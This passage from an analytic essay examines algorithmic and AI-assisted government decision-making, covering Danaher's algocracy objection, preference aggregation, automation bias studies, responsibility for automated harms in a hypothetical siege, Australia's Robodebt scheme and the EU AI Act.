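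Albania has therefore not tested whether software resists corruption, but the case shows that one place to look for weakness is among the people who write a program's specifications, enter its data and approve its updates, because they may have relatives to favour. The investigation also covers the kidnapping of a technology entrepreneur, Gerond Meçe, in August 2025, a month before Diella's promotion. He said the kidnappers threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Whoever sent them evidently thought that an ordinary written objection could do some damage, which suggests that the older safeguards still have some value.

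### Danaher's objection

If Diella worked exactly as advertised, Danaher would still object. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. (He doesn't mean that computers have seized power.) He models his argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund, who set out where a concern for results can lead:

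1. Some outcomes are better than others, and we should judge a way of deciding by the outcomes it produces.
2. Some people know more than others about which outcomes are better.
3. A way of deciding is more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority.
4. So authority should go to the people who know most.

The argument that those who know most should govern becomes an argument for replacing them with a computer if the computer knows more. Estlund rejects rule by those who know most because governments coerce people, and so must justify how they decide with reasons those people can understand. Danaher applies the same test to software. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to understand them and take part in them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, which threatens legitimacy however good the results are.

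Danaher also thinks results matter. A court that tortured witnesses would be illegitimate even if its verdicts became more accurate, and so would a court that listened to everyone respectfully but reached disastrous decisions. A government may therefore have to give up some understanding to get better outcomes, and he is pessimistic about keeping both.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example of lost understanding. Software assigns each new item to wherever there is shelf space, so a book may end up beside a kettle, and workers can find things only by following a route the computer gives them. They know the system's purpose but could not run the warehouse without it. Danaher thinks a general idea of the purpose is not enough when a state exercises power over its citizens. In his view, citizens don't need to follow every line of code, but they must be able to examine and challenge the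 factors the system uses.

An obvious objection is that citizens cannot follow expert government either, since hardly anyone can check a central bank's model of inflation. Danaher answers that deferring to experts is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between those who understand and everyone else. Appointing officials to review the software doesn't satisfy him, because the officials would not understand some systems either, and everyone else would have to depend on them for the rest.

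The reply seems stronger than Danaher allows, at least for decisions about means. A citizen who can't check the bank's model relies on rival economists, opposition politicians and journalists who can, and she can vote against the government that appointed the bankers. She needs somebody independent, with a motive to find fault, to understand the system well enough to challenge it. Such critics could easily understand the governor's two-constraint truck program, but not software whose output neither they nor the minister can trace to any particular factor.

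The reply is much weaker for decisions about aims. A nurse may need an expert to tell her how long 28 loads of supplies will last, but she can judge for herself that she would accept a greater risk of losing the next village to keep the children's ward open. A soldier in that village can disagree with her without consulting an expert either.

### Which objections would better AI remove?

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a company that supplies a government with software for important decisions about its citizens. The company's chief executive, a better social thinker than anyone in office, has the software follow her own principles instead of the ones the government asked for. The officials do not understand the software well enough to notice, and the community is better off.

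An automated system could govern by principles that a company executive chose, and citizens might have no complaint about the results. Loi and Spielkamp, however, draw on a democratic theory that treats accountability to the governed as part of self-government, as well as a way to get good decisions. Citizens governed by the executive's principles have no more say in them than they would under a kindly king, even if she publishes all the code and removes every error. This would matter a good deal if she sold the company, because the new owner could change the principles without the citizens' agreement.

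The common objections to automated government therefore respond differently to better technology:

| Objection | Could better AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| It makes mistakes | Largely, where later events show who was right |
| Nobody can follow its reasoning | Perhaps, if critics can check the explanations it gives |
| It treats some groups unfairly | Partly, once people agree on what counts as unfair |
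| Corrupt people run it | No, although audits might help |
| Citizens have no equal say in its aims | No |

No government achieves the ideal of equal control over common decisions. A donor who dines with ministers has more influence than a nurse, but the nurse can still vote, organise and stand for office. If a machine set the government's aims, neither of them would be able to vote on those aims.

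Citizens could also use their equal votes to put a machine in charge, as in Scott Alexander's proposal for an elected AI president. If they could dismiss it as easily as they elected it, much of the objection would no longer apply, because they would still control the most important decision. They would keep more control if its mandate expired every two weeks than if it served a five-year term, because they could reconsider more often. They would also need news about the machine's performance from a source independent of it, since it might by then be running the telephone network.

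### What preference data leave out

A machine might be built to give everyone an equal say by working out what they all want and calculating the best compromise. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac has so much data on the population that it can work out who should govern after interviewing a single voter. Suppose the governor had a system nearly as good that could predict any choice anyone in the region would make.

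She has ten spare truckloads. Iryna needs oxygen and Pavlo needs heating fuel. The program finds that each of them considers an even split exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten loads and a 40 per cent chance of getting none. It gives each person a score of 1 for getting everything and 0 for getting nothing, which makes the split worth 0.6 to each. Then it adds the scores:

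| Plan | Iryna | Pavlo | Total | Total if Iryna's scores double | Total if Pavlo's scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All oxygen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Five loads each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All heating fuel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The split has the highest total, but the programmer chose the scale from 0 to 1. If she doubles all of Iryna's scores, every prediction about Iryna stays the same, because a 60 per cent chance of 2 is worth as much as a certain 1.2. But sending only oxygen now has the highest total. If she doubles Pavlo's scores instead, sending only heating fuel has the highest total. No further data about either person's choices could show which scale is right.

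Suppose that Iryna will die without oxygen and Pavlo will be cold for a week. Their choices between gambles look identical, because each person's scores compare only that person's own outcomes. Using the same scale for both is a bad moral decision, because it treats her death and his cold week as equal losses. The choice of scale can also determine who gets anything at all, since a small change in a weight can shift an optimiser's whole allocation.

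The program could ask a different question, such as whether people would rather be in Iryna's position or Pavlo's. Nearly everyone would say Pavlo's, so the question would settle easy cases like this one. In a harder case, such as a choice between ten patients and a platoon that might be attacked, people's answers would differ. The program would then need a rule for combining the answers. It might count everyone's answer equally, or give more weight to those with the most to lose, but people also disagree about which rule it should use.

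Choices are also an unreliable guide to what people care about. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that records of preferences mix values with habits, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her family looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. In the siege, a clinic that stopped asking for oxygen because nobody answered its last three requests would look like a clinic that needed none.

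Their deeper complaint is that a ranking leaves out the reasons for it. One group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits on it to protect people's dignity. They can debate these reasons, and some may change their minds. A list of preferences records only that the two groups rank things differently, which makes their disagreement look like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values together with the reasons behind them. This would give a machine better information, but there would still be only ten trucks, even if Iryna and Pavlo both had excellent reasons for what they wanted.

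In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) doubt that there is a single collective will for a machine to discover. What a public seems to want depends partly on how somebody asks. Opinion polls use a small random sample to represent everyone. On platforms such as Pol.is, participants write their own statements and vote on one another's, and software then looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. That method might well show that the whole region supports keeping the hospitals open, but it would be less likely to pick out a statement about how many loads to take from the army, because people would be divided over it.

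### Representatives that bargain at machine speed

Edelman and colleagues think democratic renegotiation, which can take years or decades, is too slow for a world that technology keeps changing. They propose, among other things, AI systems that look for agreements that benefit every side and "democratic agents" that negotiate over infrastructure in real time. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Alexander's proposal to give each citizen an AI delegate is similar.

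Such delegates could find useful trades. The army may need fuel by Friday, while a hospital that doesn't need its generator fuel until Sunday has booked Thursday's trucks. Their programs could find within a second that both sides would gain by swapping days, a trade that overworked officers might miss because they never compared timetables.

Other disputes have a winner and a loser, and there the result of bargaining depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose the delegates have 100 loads to divide. If they don't agree, the army, which guards the depot, will take 50 loads, the hospitals will get 10, and the other 40 will rot in the confusion. A standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. With *a* loads for the army and *h* for the hospitals, that means maximising:

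(*a* − 50)(*h* − 10), where *a* + *h* = 100

The product is largest when the two gains are equal. Each side gains 20 loads, so the army gets 70 and the hospitals 30. If a law guaranteed each side 30 loads when talks failed, the same method would give each of them 50. The delegates would be equally fast and clever in both cases. The hospitals would get 20 more loads because the law had already settled how far the army may use force to get supplies.

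A delegate can also act on opinions that the person it represents no longer holds. A woman who supports the army on Monday may change her mind on Tuesday after hearing the hospital's director on the radio, while her delegate keeps bargaining based on her earlier view. She can override it, but only if she follows the negotiations closely enough to know when to, which the scheme was meant to spare her. Danaher considered giving every citizen a personal AI assistant but doubted that it would restore their influence, because most people could not build their own and would depend on whoever did. If one company supplied the model behind every delegate, a single bias in it could skew 400,000 votes at once.

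### Helping people argue

A more modest proposal is to use AI to support public debate while people still do the debating. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and that even well-funded deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens studies an issue and discusses it, reach only a few hundred. Language models could help more people take part by prompting them to reflect before they post, translating for them, moderating discussions and summarising thousands of contributions, at little extra cost per person.

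Enríquez and colleagues would use AI to speed up access to information, but not to speed up deliberation or reach conclusions on anyone's behalf. People change their views by hearing others and having to justify themselves, which takes time. Revel and Pénigaud similarly think a computed summary of public opinion can help people choose a direction, as a compass does, but that using one to make binding decisions is dangerously misguided.

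In the siege, the cabinet might receive 3,000 messages the night before its two-hour meeting on priorities. A language model could sort them by morning, which no official could do. Suppose 12 come from dialysis patients whose clinic is about to lose power. A summary of the ten most common concerns would leave them out, because they make up only 0.4 per cent of the total. Enríquez and colleagues warn that summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views. The governor could reduce the risk by requiring the program to pass on every message that reports a threat to life, however rare, and by having an official read a random sample of the rest.

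The proposal is a position paper, and most of its evidence for the benefits of deliberation comes from organised forums where people had time to talk. This provides little evidence about deliberation in a town under fire, although a cabinet that sets its priorities once a fortnight would have time to use a summary of people's messages. The proposal's weakness is that whoever summarises the messages partly decides what the cabinet discusses, and a cabinet that never checks the messages themselves has let someone else set its agenda.

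### When the decision is whether to fight

War is among the gravest aims a government can choose, and AI could affect that choice in two ways. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, describe automated defences that might start a conflict by responding to an attack, and decision support systems that would give leaders forecasts or recommendations. They believe that AI will soon be used more directly in such decisions, and that leaders may be tempted to hand over responsibility to programs whose fluent answers look like judgement.

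Between 2019 and 2021, an American special forces unit tried software called Raven Sentry, which reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with 70 per cent accuracy. If that meant that seven warnings in ten were correct, a government that struck first on every similar warning about its neighbours would attack without cause three times in ten. The software cannot determine whether that risk is ever acceptable.

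Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics, and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that relying on AI could weaken a state's ability to learn from its own decisions, even if people always make the final choice. A state learns, in their sense, when it examines what it did and then changes its rules and procedures. Their example is Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The inquiry concluded that war had not been a last resort and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then revised how advice reaches ministers and how the government reviews a failing strategy.

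Erskine and Davis expect AI to obstruct this process in four ways:

- New systems disrupt the existing chains of advice and responsibility, and the habits of review that go with them.
- Investigators can't reconstruct a decision if part of it came from a model whose output nobody can explain.
- Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, becomes official procedure when an organisation cuts the time it allows for checks.
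- Models trained on the past favour what the state has done before and make new options harder to see.

They call the result "institutional atrophy". A state in this condition would also respond less to foreign criticism, because it could no longer work out whether the critics were right.

Erskine and Davis present this as a risk for others to test, and they give no example of a state that has already atrophied. Some of the obstacles look easier to avoid than others. They accept that the disruption may be temporary, and a government can require time for checks in its procedures. Dependence on past data is a matter of degree, since human advisers are also prone to rely too heavily on the last war. Opaque models are the most serious obstacle, because an inquiry cannot find out why such a model produced its output, even if everyone involved cooperates.

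Britain's experience also shows how slow and uncertain learning is without AI. The inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion and had to rely on documents and the memories of people with reputations to protect. Software could help in one respect, because investigators can rerun a program with one figure changed to see whether it still recommends war, which they cannot do with a cabinet. But they need the program and data as they were at the time of the decision, and they would still have to ask ministers why they accepted the recommendation.

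## Who answers when an automated allocation does harm?

When an automated allocation does harm, someone can usually answer for it, but often a different person gets the blame. An inquiry into a war can start with the ministers who decided to fight it. But when an automated supply plan leaves a hospital without oxygen, several people may each have had a small part in the failure, and the officer who approved the plan may have had the least control over it.

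### Thirty missing escort hours

One morning in the besieged region, the governor's program plans 50 army loads and 50 civilian loads, which need 150 hours of escort time. Only 120 hours are available because three escort vehicles broke down on Sunday. The army's trucks leave first and use 100 of those hours, which leaves enough for 20 civilian loads. The other 30 stay in the depot, including a convoy with oxygen for the southern hospital, where four patients die that night.

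An investigator works out what each person knew and could have changed:

| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk in the escort unit | Three vehicles had broken down | She told her own headquarters, and could have told the supply ministry too |
| Ministry programmers who built the model | The program reuses the last figure when no new report arrives | They could have made it show a warning after a day |
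| Official who set the weights and the order of departure | The army's trucks would leave first | He could have sent the oxygen first |
| Approving officer | Her screen showed 150 hours | She could have telephoned the escort unit, given time |
| Staff at the software company | Old figures had caused trouble for another customer | They could have told the ministry |

The clerk's part in this is realistic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that data such as escort availability often stay in individual units' files.

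Everyone in the table has a partial excuse. The clerk reported the breakdown to the people she answered to, and the official saw no harm in sending the army first while there were escorts for everybody. But some could have prevented the deaths much more easily than others. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Here that points to the programmers and the official, not the officer. The programmers could have added a warning in an afternoon, and the official's change would not have hurt the army on a normal day.

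### Many hands, a gap and a crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together, and preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance is not always an excuse. The programmers didn't know about Sunday's breakdowns, for example, but they knew that reports sometimes fail to arrive.

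In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias raised a different problem, that of machines that learn from experience and so change their own behaviour while in use. We normally hold the operator of a machine responsible because she knows how it behaves and can control it. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what a learning machine does, Matthias argued, it would be unjust to blame either of them. He concluded that society must then give up these machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they do.

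The governor's program does not create this gap, because it applies a fixed formula and anyone with access can trace the 150 to last week's report. A learning system might create one if it estimated escort hours from fuel use, radio traffic and weather, and was accurate for 200 days before it made an error. Nobody would have entered a false figure, and perhaps nobody could explain how the system reached the wrong estimate.

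In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft.

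The person closest to an automated system may be partly at fault when it does harm. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators faulted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for watching her phone, but they also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

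In the siege, the approving officer is the obvious candidate for this treatment, because the record shows her name and when she approved the plan. Dismissing her would satisfy the hospital's director for a while, but the program would keep reusing old figures.

### Choosing to use the system

One reply to Matthias is that putting a system into use is itself an act someone can answer for. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops this idea for autonomous weapons. On her account, people deserve blame only if they acted freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. Nobody can meet those conditions during an action that takes milliseconds, but a commander can meet them beforehand, much as a patient can sign a directive about her medical care before she loses the ability to decide.

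Devitt calls the military version an "advance control directive". Commanders would first work with the system in trials and simulations, slowing down fast decisions enough to follow each one. They would then authorise what it may do later, and take responsibility for having done so. She leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough for this to work.

Supply software is easier to test than a weapon. Suppose trials show that one daily plan in 50 rests on an out-of-date figure. Over a siege of 100 days, the governor should expect about two bad plans. She can't know which days will be affected, but she can keep some escorts in reserve for oxygen. If she doesn't, not knowing the day is no defence.

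The reply works less well when the person who deployed the system had little real choice. The company may have hidden the failure rate, or a superior may have ordered her to install the software before anyone could test it. Hegseth's order to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their release leaves little time for the kind of trials Devitt describes. But in such cases, responsibility mostly moves to the company or the superior.

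Separating blame from accountability in Bovens's sense also helps, because a government can decide in advance who must answer for harm. It can require the transport minister to answer to parliament for every automated plan, even if she has done nothing wrong. Imprisoning a blameless minister would be unjust, but requiring her to explain the deaths, pay compensation from public funds and correct the program would not. The patients' families would then have someone to question even if nobody was to blame.

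### Four hundred approvals in twenty minutes

Governments often promise that a person will approve every automated decision. An officer who has 20 minutes to approve 400 allocations has three seconds for each. If a proper check takes a minute, she can properly check only 20. If four of the 400 contain errors and she chooses which to check at random, she has less than a one in five chance of checking any of the four.

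Reading more carefully would not have revealed the missing escorts, because all 400 lines were consistent with one another and with the 150 hours on her screen. To find the mistake, she had to check the screen against outside information, and a five-minute call to the escort unit would have used up the time for 100 allocations.

Experiments suggest that people also miss errors they have the means to catch. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted,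 students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

Those were students using equipment that was new to them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice available from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, who had correct advice throughout. Part of the difference may therefore come from lacking correct advice on those three cases rather than from being misled.

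Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2025). They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved the experts' work overall, but wrong advice also led experts to abandon correct estimates, at a rate the researchers put at 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

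*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer especially to computers, but it doesn't show that human approval is an effective check, because an officer might accept advice from either source without checking it.

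None of these experiments tested a supply officer under shellfire with three seconds for each decision. The closest wartime evidence is about targeting. Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'* (2024), for +972 Magazine, that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target that software had suggested, mostly confirming that it was a man. His sources were anonymous, and the Israeli military says its analysts verify such intelligence independently. Toh and Ayoub note in *The Business of Military AI* (2026) that several media investigations found those checks uneven.

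Deferring to software does the most harm when the person would have done better alone. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that software developed under Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 per cent. Newer versions may well be better, but a soldier who deferred to that one would have made more mistakes.

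In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame. Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it.

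His criticism is convincing for the officer with 400 lines, but less so for one who reviews five unusual convoys a day, knows the roads, and can hold a convoy back without anyone's permission. A government that relies on this officer's approval should be able to say how many planted errors she caught last month.

### Australia's averaging rule

The best-documented case of harm from an automated government decision is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in peacetime from 2015 to 2019. Its purpose was to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the rule:

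1. Take a person's income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to prove that she reported correctly.
5. If she can't, demand repayment of the benefits she was supposedly not entitled to.

Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the rule treats her as having hidden A$13,000. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, her calculated debt is A$6,500. Every figure in the calculation comes from a correct record, but the rule wrongly assumes that she earned the same amount all year. She has to disprove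 that assumption, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went without food or killed themselves because of the debts.

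In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ. The Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, went ahead anyway. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Human Services manager deliberately misled Social Services officials into thinking that the scheme would not use averaging. Staff checking cases by hand had already used averages as a last resort, so some of his colleagues honestly believed that nothing important was changing, but automation made averaging the default.

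The proposal that reached a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, presented it as one of 51 proposals from his portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and worked mainly from summaries. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Morrison had no reason to suspect that the proposal was misleading, and that ministers with so much to approve had to trust their departments. Like the officer with 400 allocations, ministers can approve things without checking them, so a cabinet's approval doesn't prove that it deliberated.

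Later checks also failed. After public criticism in late 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. A senior Social Services official misled the Ombudsman about the department's earlier legal concerns, and in April 2017 the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with the law. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The scheme still continued for everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level decisions, so a successful challenge did little to help other people.

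Correction took years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Lawyers advise against averaging |
| March 2015 | Cabinet committee approves the scheme |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advises that parts of it are unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government says it will stop raising debts solely from averages |
| 2020 | It cancels the debts and agrees to settle a class action |
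| July 2023 | A royal commission reports |
| March 2026 | The anti-corruption body publishes its findings |
| June 2026 | A court approves a further A$548.5 million settlement |

The last of these was possible because the royal commission had uncovered new evidence that led to the first settlement being reopened (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government then had to plan a law so that compensation for about 125,000 people would not count as income and so reduce their benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

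Australia eventually established who had done what, but the personal consequences were slight, and taxpayers paid the compensation. The anti-corruption body found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both had already retired, and the body did not refer them for prosecution because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

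The body also thought that competent, independent legal advice before the cabinet meeting would very likely have stopped the scheme or forced a change in the law. It said a "rushed and unrealistic timetable" contributed to the manager's deception. Waiting a few weeks for a lawyer's opinion would have been a short delay compared with the five years that followed.

### What war would add

Robodebt's victims had advantages that people in a siege might not have. They received letters, so they knew the government had made a decision about them. They could look for payslips, appeal to a tribunal and talk to journalists. A patient whose oxygen never arrives may not know that any program considered her hospital. In wartime a government can classify convoy records because they reveal routes, and officials can use that classification to hide a mistake.

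Urgency weakens the remaining checks. Australian officials avoided the lawyers even in peacetime, when they were rushing to meet a budget timetable. A wartime ministry has a better excuse for haste, and it would be harder to tell when an official was abusing that excuse. The harm can also be harder to undo, since Australia could repay the shop worker, however late, but no ministry can reverse a death.

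Missing records may matter most. Operation Myrtleford's investigators had thousands of documents and evidence from more than 40 witnesses. *Lost to History* (Peter Sleeth and Hal Bernton, ProPublica and The Seattle Times, 2012) reported that many US Army units had lost or deleted field records from Iraq and Afghanistan. Some had wiped their computers before going home, and veterans later struggled to prove what had happened to them. In the siege, a shell could destroy the depot's server, or an official could falsely claim that one had.

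War can shorten the time it takes to recognize an error, though. Robodebt's officials could dismiss complaints for years because each debt looked plausible on its own. When a convoy fails to arrive, hospital staff know within hours. If the hospital's director can reach someone with authority over the trucks, that person can correct the escort figure before the next plan.

### What suppliers keep to themselves

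The investigator in the siege also needs the software company's help, and the contract may not require it. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described how software makers claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs do.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles state that its personnel remain responsible for how they use AI and that AI methods should be auditable, as Public Citizen notes. Toh and Ayoub point out that these principles bind no one unless the Pentagon writes them into directives or contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the military with technology companies, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets showing how they met the principles. In 2022 it found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff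 and tools to check, so it depended on suppliers to monitor themselves.

Outside scrutiny is weaker still. According to Toh and Ayoub, the military's inventories of AI systems are secret, and a 2024 presidential memorandum on national security AI did not require agencies to show Congress their lists of high-impact uses. Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of 268 major weapons systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives no guidance on how to divide responsibility among operators, commanders and developers when a weapon unlawfully harms civilians. Lawfare's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) warned that a defence bill then before Congress would further reduce suppliers' disclosures and testing requirements.

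Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting AI companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She has a point, but buyers should still ask the companies, because they know the most about how their systems fail. The conflict becomes a problem when nobody else can check their answers.

Most of this evidence is about weapons and intelligence, so it doesn't prove that suppliers of routing software behave the same way. Some secrecy is also justified, because a government that publishes how it chooses roads helps anyone planning an ambush. But that risk doesn't justify the company withholding its method from the ministry that bought the software or from an investigator with a security clearance.

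### Can an auditor question a log?

Supporters of automation can fairly reply to some of these worries that people are hard to audit too. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than in human decisions. A manager who rejects an applicant may hide her reasons or not know them herself. An investigator can inspect an algorithm's data and objective and test what it would have done with a different applicant. The argument depends on rules requiring designers to keep the necessary records and show them to investigators.

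In the siege, an investigator with the right files could rerun Tuesday's plan with 120 escort hours. The program would then send enough civilian loads to cover the hospital convoy at any weight between 1 and 2, so the official's choice of 1.5 did not cause the failure. The investigator could also run a thousand old plans to see whether one district kept losing its supplies. If a colonel had divided the trucks from memory, she could only ask him for his reasons, and he would have had a week to change his account.

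Robodebt shows how much such a test can miss. Rerunning the averaging rule would have produced the same debts every time, because the computer applied it as officials intended. The important evidence was in legal advice, emails and the memories of people who had kept quiet about the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended documenting the assumptions behind such schemes and setting standards for recording important decisions and discussions, as well as opening algorithms to independent experts.

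The claim that logs are easier to audit seems right for calculations, as long as an investigator can still rerun them. If the plan relied on a language model that the supplier has since withdrawn, she may not be able to rerun them. She can learn much less from the logs about why people chose the rule or ignored a warning.

A log can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. If it records only that the officer approved the oxygen plan at 3.14 a.m., it is evidence against her. It becomes evidence about the people who designed her job if it also records that she had 400 plans to approve in 20 minutes and that her screen gave no date for the escort figure.

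## What does emergency law allow, and which safeguards work at speed?

Emergency law leaves governments free to automate a great deal, mostly because the main rules on automated decisions don't cover defence. A government at war therefore has little to suspend. Some human rights still apply in any emergency, but beyond those, people must rely on safeguards that the government or parliament has set up. The quickest of these are decisions people make before an operation begins and checks they carry out while it is under way.

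### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. If the besieged region were in the EU and the governor's program only divided shells among batteries, the act would not apply. But the program also sends oxygen to hospitals, and according to the act's preamble, the act covers systems with both military and civilian purposes.

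Most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care, and systems that sort emergency calls, set priorities for ambulances and fire engines, or triage emergency patients. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, and make logging and human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess how such a system will affect people's rights before they first use it.

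A program that ranks patients for a ventilator is clearly high-risk, but one that sets how much oxygen each hospital gets may not be, because it ranks hospitals rather than people. The same patients can still die as a result of its allocations. The governor's simple optimiser might not count as AI, since the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some traditional optimisation methods.

The high-risk duties have not started. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

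Once the duties apply, Article 46 will let governments use some systems before the developer completes the usual conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the act's requirements. A national regulator can allow this for a limited period while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission, provided they request it during or soon after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Discarding the results works for a list of benefit claimants but cannot undo sending an ambulance to the wrong street.

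The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence without that condition. The Council's founding statute of 1949 also excludes defence from its work.

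### Rights that survive an emergency

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 parties, has no general exemption for defence. Article 4 lets a state suspend some of its obligations under the treaty during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The measures it takes must go no further than the situation strictly requires and not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must tell the other parties what it has suspended and why.

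No state may suspend the right to life or the bans on torture and slavery. The UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 2001 that people must have an effective remedy even in an emergency, and in 2018 that protecting life can require measures to give people access to food, water, health care and electricity. These interpretations are not binding in themselves, and they don't determine how many of 100 truckloads should go to hospitals. But they give the governor a legal reason to guarantee civilians a minimum supply and to let a hospital challenge her decision.

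### American powers over supply

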